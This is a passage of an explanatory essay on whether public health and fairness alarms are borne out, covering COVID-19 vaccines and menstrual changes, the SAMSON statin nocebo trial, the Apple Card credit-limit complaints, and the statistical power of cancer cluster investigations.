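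Some doctors and public health experts responded in the media that there was "no data" or "no biological mechanism", or suggested stress as the cause. Trial data were missing only because nobody had collected them. A mechanism was plausible, since vaccines cause inflammation, which can affect bleeding and the repair of the womb's lining. Lee and colleagues also cite a 1913 study in which more than half of the women reported menstrual irregularities after a typhoid vaccine.

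In an online survey of 39,129 vaccinated people, 42% of those with regular periods reported heavier bleeding after vaccination and 44% reported no change. These figures can't show how common the problem was, because people who had noticed a change were more likely to take part and there was no unvaccinated group for comparison. The survey was more useful for showing which changes researchers should look for.

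Data from people who already recorded their periods in an app provided a better test. Edelman, Boniface and colleagues (2022), in *Association between menstrual cycle length and covid-19 vaccination*, found a small, probably temporary change in cycle length and no change in how many days people bled. The review *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* reports that the study covered 19,622 people, and that vaccinated people's cycles were 0.71 days longer after the first dose and 0.56 days longer after the second than those of unvaccinated people. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women’s Health Study* reports increases of about half a day with the two-dose vaccines, after which cycles returned to their usual length. Payne, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk*, say the small, temporary increase has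 been consistently demonstrated in adults.

An average can hide larger effects on a few people. An average increase of 0.7 days could mean that every period came about 17 hours late, or that seven people in 100 waited an extra ten days and the rest had no change.

The evidence for heavier bleeding is weaker. *COVID-19 and abnormal uterine bleeding* describes a study of 9,555 app users in which vaccinated and unvaccinated people had the same number of heavy bleeding days. But about 38% of vaccinated people recorded more bleeding overall than usual after the first dose, compared with 34.5% of unvaccinated people over a similar period. On these figures, about nine in ten of the vaccinated people who bled more would have done so without the vaccine.

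The main app studies also excluded many of the people whose reports were most surprising, including those who had gone through menopause or used hormonal contraceptives. In Lee's survey, 66% of the 238 postmenopausal people who were not taking hormones reported bleeding. Blix, Laake and colleagues later studied such women in Norway and found that unexpected bleeding was two to three times as common in the four weeks after vaccination as before it.

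The public had therefore noticed a real effect, and in October 2022 the European Medicines Agency recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a possible side effect of the two mRNA vaccines. The evidence did not support the fear that vaccines damage fertility. Lee and colleagues think that experts' early dismissals helped this fear to spread. Avoiding the vaccine would not necessarily have prevented a change in cycle length, because Alvergne, Boniface and colleagues (2023), in *Associations Among Menstrual Cycle Length, Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19), and Vaccination*, found that COVID-19 itself was associated with a similar change.

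### Statins and the SAMSON trial

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle pain or other symptoms. A patient whose pain began soon after she started the tablets and faded after she stopped may conclude that the drug caused it. But if she expected the tablets to hurt her, that expectation could also have caused the pain.

SAMSON, a British trial published in 2020, separated the two. It recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms that appeared within two weeks. Each received 12 bottles to use one month at a time in random order: four of statins, four of placebos and four empty. Every day they scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The share of the extra symptoms that also appeared on placebo was

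(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.89

or about 90%. The patients had accurately observed that they felt worse when they took the tablets. As with nausea in cancer trials, nobody was in a better position to say whether the symptoms were there. They were mostly wrong to blame the drug.

The trial is also a partial answer to Prior's objection that one person's experience can't identify a cause. Each patient could test the drug on herself by comparing her months on statins with her months on placebo. Six months after the trial, half of the participants had restarted statins.

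The average does not rule out a real reaction in a few of the 60, and four months on each treatment is a short test for one person. Statins also cause serious muscle damage in rare cases, which a trial this small could not study. In 2022 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled large placebo-controlled trials and found that muscle pain or weakness was 7% more common on statins in the first year, so the drug caused about one in 15 of the reports from people taking it (0.07/1.07).

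### The Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns, and he said she had the better credit score. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that his limit was ten times his wife's. Both men suspected that the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, discriminated against women.

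A couple can compare their own two credit limits, but they can't see the bank's other decisions or rerun any of them the way Twitter's users could rerun the image cropping. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit histories had generally received similar results.

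The department attributed many of the complaints to a misunderstanding. Couples who shared their money expected equal limits, but the bank assessed each person's own credit record. Someone who uses a card on her husband's account may have a thin record of her own, even if she pays half the bills. The department found no evidence for the explanation that had made the complaint famous, but it did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had left people unable to find out why their limits differed.

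Its finding answers a legal question, but some customers may have been asking a different one. Suppose a bank gives a $12,000 limit to people with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. If half of the men and a quarter of the women have such a mortgage, the average limit is $8,000 for men and $6,000 for women. Yet men and women with the same mortgage status get the same limit. American law can treat a rule with unequal effects as discrimination, but a lender can defend the rule if it serves a legitimate business need. More data on applicants can't settle whether a fair system should give a wife credit for finances she shares with her husband, because that depends on what the system should be required to do.

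### When an alarm stays unconfirmed

An investigation can fail to confirm a correct alarm because it covers too few people. Suppose pollution has doubled the cancer risk in a village that would otherwise have two cases on average. At the usual 5% standard, investigators need at least six cases to call the excess significant. The village will have four on average, so the chance of reaching six is only 21%. In a town that would otherwise have 20 cases on average, the chance of detecting the same doubling would be about 97%.

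Suppose 20 of 100 such villages really had a doubled risk. Investigators would confirm about four of them and miss the other 16. They would also confirm one or two of the remaining 80 villages by chance. About 94 alarms would remain unconfirmed, and roughly one in six of those would be right. Nobody knows what share of the alarms that Goodman and colleagues reviewed were real, so we can't infer from their 13% how many of the rest were false.

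The choice of comparison can hide an excess too. *Risk of Cancer in a Community Exposed to Per- and Poly-Fluoroalkyl Substances* concerns Merrimack, New Hampshire, where industrial chemicals had contaminated the water. The contaminated area held about a third of the state's population. If the chemicals raised the risk of cancer by 50%, they would also raise the state average by about 17%, and Merrimack's risk would appear only 29% above that average. The researchers therefore also compared the town with similar towns elsewhere and with the whole country, partly in response to residents' concerns.

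The Air Force Reserve unit's result raises a similar question. If about 50 cancer cases were really expected, chance would produce 18 or fewer only about once in five million times. Either the count missed some cases, or reservists are healthier than the state population used for comparison. The alarm was probably still mistaken, because the count would have to have missed about two-thirds of the cases for the unit's cancer rate to reach the normal level.

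Some rules for deciding what to investigate require the hazard to be known already. Before it begins a full study, the Air Force generally wants at least 16 cases and requires a confirmed exposure to a known hazard. Its epidemiologists closed an inquiry about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, partly because there were too few cases and partly because the disease has no known environmental trigger. The first reason is sound because no statistical method could have shown much from so few cases, but closing inquiries for the second reason would prevent anyone from discovering a trigger this way. Jang-jeom, with its 13 cases of several different cancers, might also have had trouble qualifying, although the Air Force makes some allowance for small populations.

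The US CDC's guidance *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations* now defines a cancer cluster as an excess of the same cancer or of cancers with related causes. This helps officials dismiss meaningless mixtures of common cancers. The agency adds that a pattern that only partly fits the definition still deserves a closer look if there is a plausible environmental concern.

These objections do not justify a full study of every alarm. Britt and colleagues estimate that the Air Force saved $6.25 million by not carrying out six such studies, and Goodman and colleagues doubt that spending more on the same methods would find more causes. A cheaper improvement is to report how large an effect an investigation could have missed. If a village has three cases where two were expected, its risk could be from 0.3 to 4.4 times the normal level, so investigators can't rule out a doubling.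 If a town has 60 cases where 60 were expected, the range is 0.8 to 1.3, so investigators can rule out a doubling. Recording both alarms as "not confirmed" wrongly implies that the villagers' alarm was disproved.
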